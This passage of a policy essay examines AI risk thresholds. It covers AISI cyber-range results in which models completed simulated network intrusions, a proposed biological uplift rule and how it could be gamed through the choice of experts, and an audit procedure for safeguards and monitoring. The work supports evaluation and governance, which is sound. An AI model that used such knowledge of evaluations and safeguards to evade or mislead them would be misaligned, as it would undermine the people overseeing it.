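Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and that some Windows defences were off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

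In other ways, the results may understate the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling them "a floor, not a ceiling". Help Net Security reports that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

Each rung needs its own token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. If the two models cost the same per token, GPT-6 Astra's median run used about 187 million tokens, and a limit of 100 million would have turned many of its successes into failures. The rule should also define how to count runs that testers don't finish, because the published results include only completed ones.

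AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. A series of thresholds will keep working only if testers have the next range ready before models complete the current one.

### The biological rule

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues can only describe the rule they would like to use. Specialists would estimate how much a model raises the chance of passing each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the chance of completing the whole attack at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The increase would also have to be concentrated in acquisition, preparation and delivery, which they regard as the bottlenecks. They take the factor of two from Anthropic's warning level, as an example.

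A model would first have to perform at expert level on tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Leading models already do so on the Virology Capabilities Test, so that test would exclude few of them.

Using the 90th percentile makes the rule precautionary, because the rule applies whenever the simulation gives at least a 10% chance of a doubling. It also makes the result depend on how uncertain the specialists are. Suppose two panels both give a central estimate of 1.5 times, with 90% ranges of 1.2 to 1.9 and 0.9 to 2.5. If the estimates are lognormally distributed, the 90th percentile is about 1.8 for the first panel and 2.2 for the second, so only the second, less certain panel triggers the rule. A company could therefore avoid the trigger by choosing specialists who give narrow ranges. Language models standing in for specialists would also lower the 90th percentile if they were as overconfident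 as they appeared to be in the cyber study.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial shows how sensitive the rule could be. If their estimate for the core tasks, 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), applied to a whole attack, the 90th percentile would be just under two, which is almost enough to trigger safeguards even though the trial found no clear benefit.

The condition about bottlenecks is harder to justify. Help with planning multiplies the overall chance of success just as help with any other necessary stage does. Excluding it makes sense for measuring marginal risk, but the paper defines its biological baseline as the world before generative AI, and help with planning counts in full against that baseline. The rule has to use one baseline or the other. The paper also doesn't specify how much of the gain counts as "concentrated". A 26% improvement at each of the three bottleneck stages would double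 the total.

The rule measures a ratio, so it ignores the starting chance of success, the number of attackers and the number of deaths a successful attack would cause. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance and doubling a 5% chance would both trigger it, although the second adds 50,000 times as much expected harm if attempts and deaths per successful attack are the same.

Nobody can apply the rule yet, because it mainly depends on estimates that no published study provides. These estimates would have to cover every stage of an attack and be measured against a stated baseline, by a method that several companies accept. RAND's experiment scored whole plans rather than each stage. Anthropic's trials cover only laboratory work, and outsiders can't repeat them. There is also no test for delivery, one of the three stages the rule depends on.

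Until specialists supply those estimates, a regulator could make the companies' current practice a rule. A developer would have to apply the safeguards for the lower biological threshold unless it could show that its model gave novices little help. This would be cautious, and would at least put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the most information.

### An audit procedure

A range score measures what a model can do when its safeguards are off. To estimate the harm the model would add, an auditor also needs evidence about the safeguards and about crime. The table is based on the inputs and likely suppliers that Anterola and colleagues list.

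| Input | Evidence to demand | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Full logs of every range run, including failures | A testing body such as AISI |
| Identity checks | Share of impostors accepted, including those with forged documents or faked faces | Independent auditors |
| Filters and monitoring | Share of harmful requests answered, and share of planted misuse missed | Independent auditors |
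| Leakage | Evidence on theft of weights, hijacked accounts, corrupt insiders and purchases through intermediaries | Security auditors with access to company records |
| Ordinary cybercrime | Attempts, successes and losses for each kind of attack | Insurers, victim surveys and incident-response firms |
| Help to the most skilled attackers | Comparisons of their work with and without the model | Threat-intelligence analysts |
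| Help with each biological stage | Estimates with ranges and a stated baseline | A panel of specialists in biosecurity, weapons and biodefence |

The paper ranks help to the most skilled attackers as low in importance because they account for little of its total. That ranking now looks wrong, because a rise of one-tenth in their success rates would add about $9 billion a year under public access, and the Zero Energy results make some help to them more plausible. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so a trial that measures this would be one of the more useful ones to run next.

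An audit could then go as follows:

1. Before testing, the regulator fixes the range, harness, token budget and number of runs, and says how to count unfinished runs. It also states the tolerable level of harm, the baseline and the release condition.
2. An outside body tests the version that the company plans to release, with safeguards off. One verified completion triggers the rest of the audit.
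3. The auditor estimates harm under public access as a range, once with existing attackers using the model and once without.
4. Independent testers measure what attackers can still do with the safeguards on, and the auditor compares the result with the largest exposure scalar that the limit allows (about 1.5% for $1 billion a year, on the paper's central estimate).
5. The company publishes the results, the main assumptions and its decision. If the range of estimates includes the limit, it adds safeguards or explains why it is going ahead.

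The most sensitive evidence, such as details of filters or weight security, could go to the auditor in confidence. Outsiders would still need the resulting rates and the number of tests used to estimate them.

The audit must be repeated when its inputs change. A new checkpoint requires new range runs, and wider access or a serious jailbreak requires new safeguard tests. The marginal-risk estimate must be revised when another developer publishes an equally capable open model. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about four months after Mythos Preview first did, so reviewing capabilities yearly would be too slow. A yearly review suits the crime figures better because surveys take time. It would also let analysts compare past predictions with recorded losses, as Murray and colleagues recommend.

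### What the law can compel

No law yet requires companies to meet a shared threshold like this one. Under SB 53, California can penalize a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, but not for missing a shared threshold. Anterola and colleagues expect the estimates to improve over time as companies file the incident reports required by SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The reports could supply some of the missing data on attacks, but they don't give an auditor access to a company's safeguards.

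The EU has more of the necessary powers. The AI Act imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues point out that the Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and a company could use an expected-harm estimate to show that its measures are proportionate. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can request documents from a developer and, in some circumstances, get access to a model to evaluate it. It could use these powers to collect much of the evidence in the table. But the Act doesn't set a completion rate or dollar amount that would count as a failure.

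The EU could add a common threshold through the code of practice that accompanies the Act, and California could do so through a successor to SB 53. Companies could act sooner by writing the threshold into their own frameworks, and California could then use SB 53 to penalize any company that ignored it. But a company could later remove the threshold by revising its framework, as Anthropic did when it removed its whole cyber category in a single revision.
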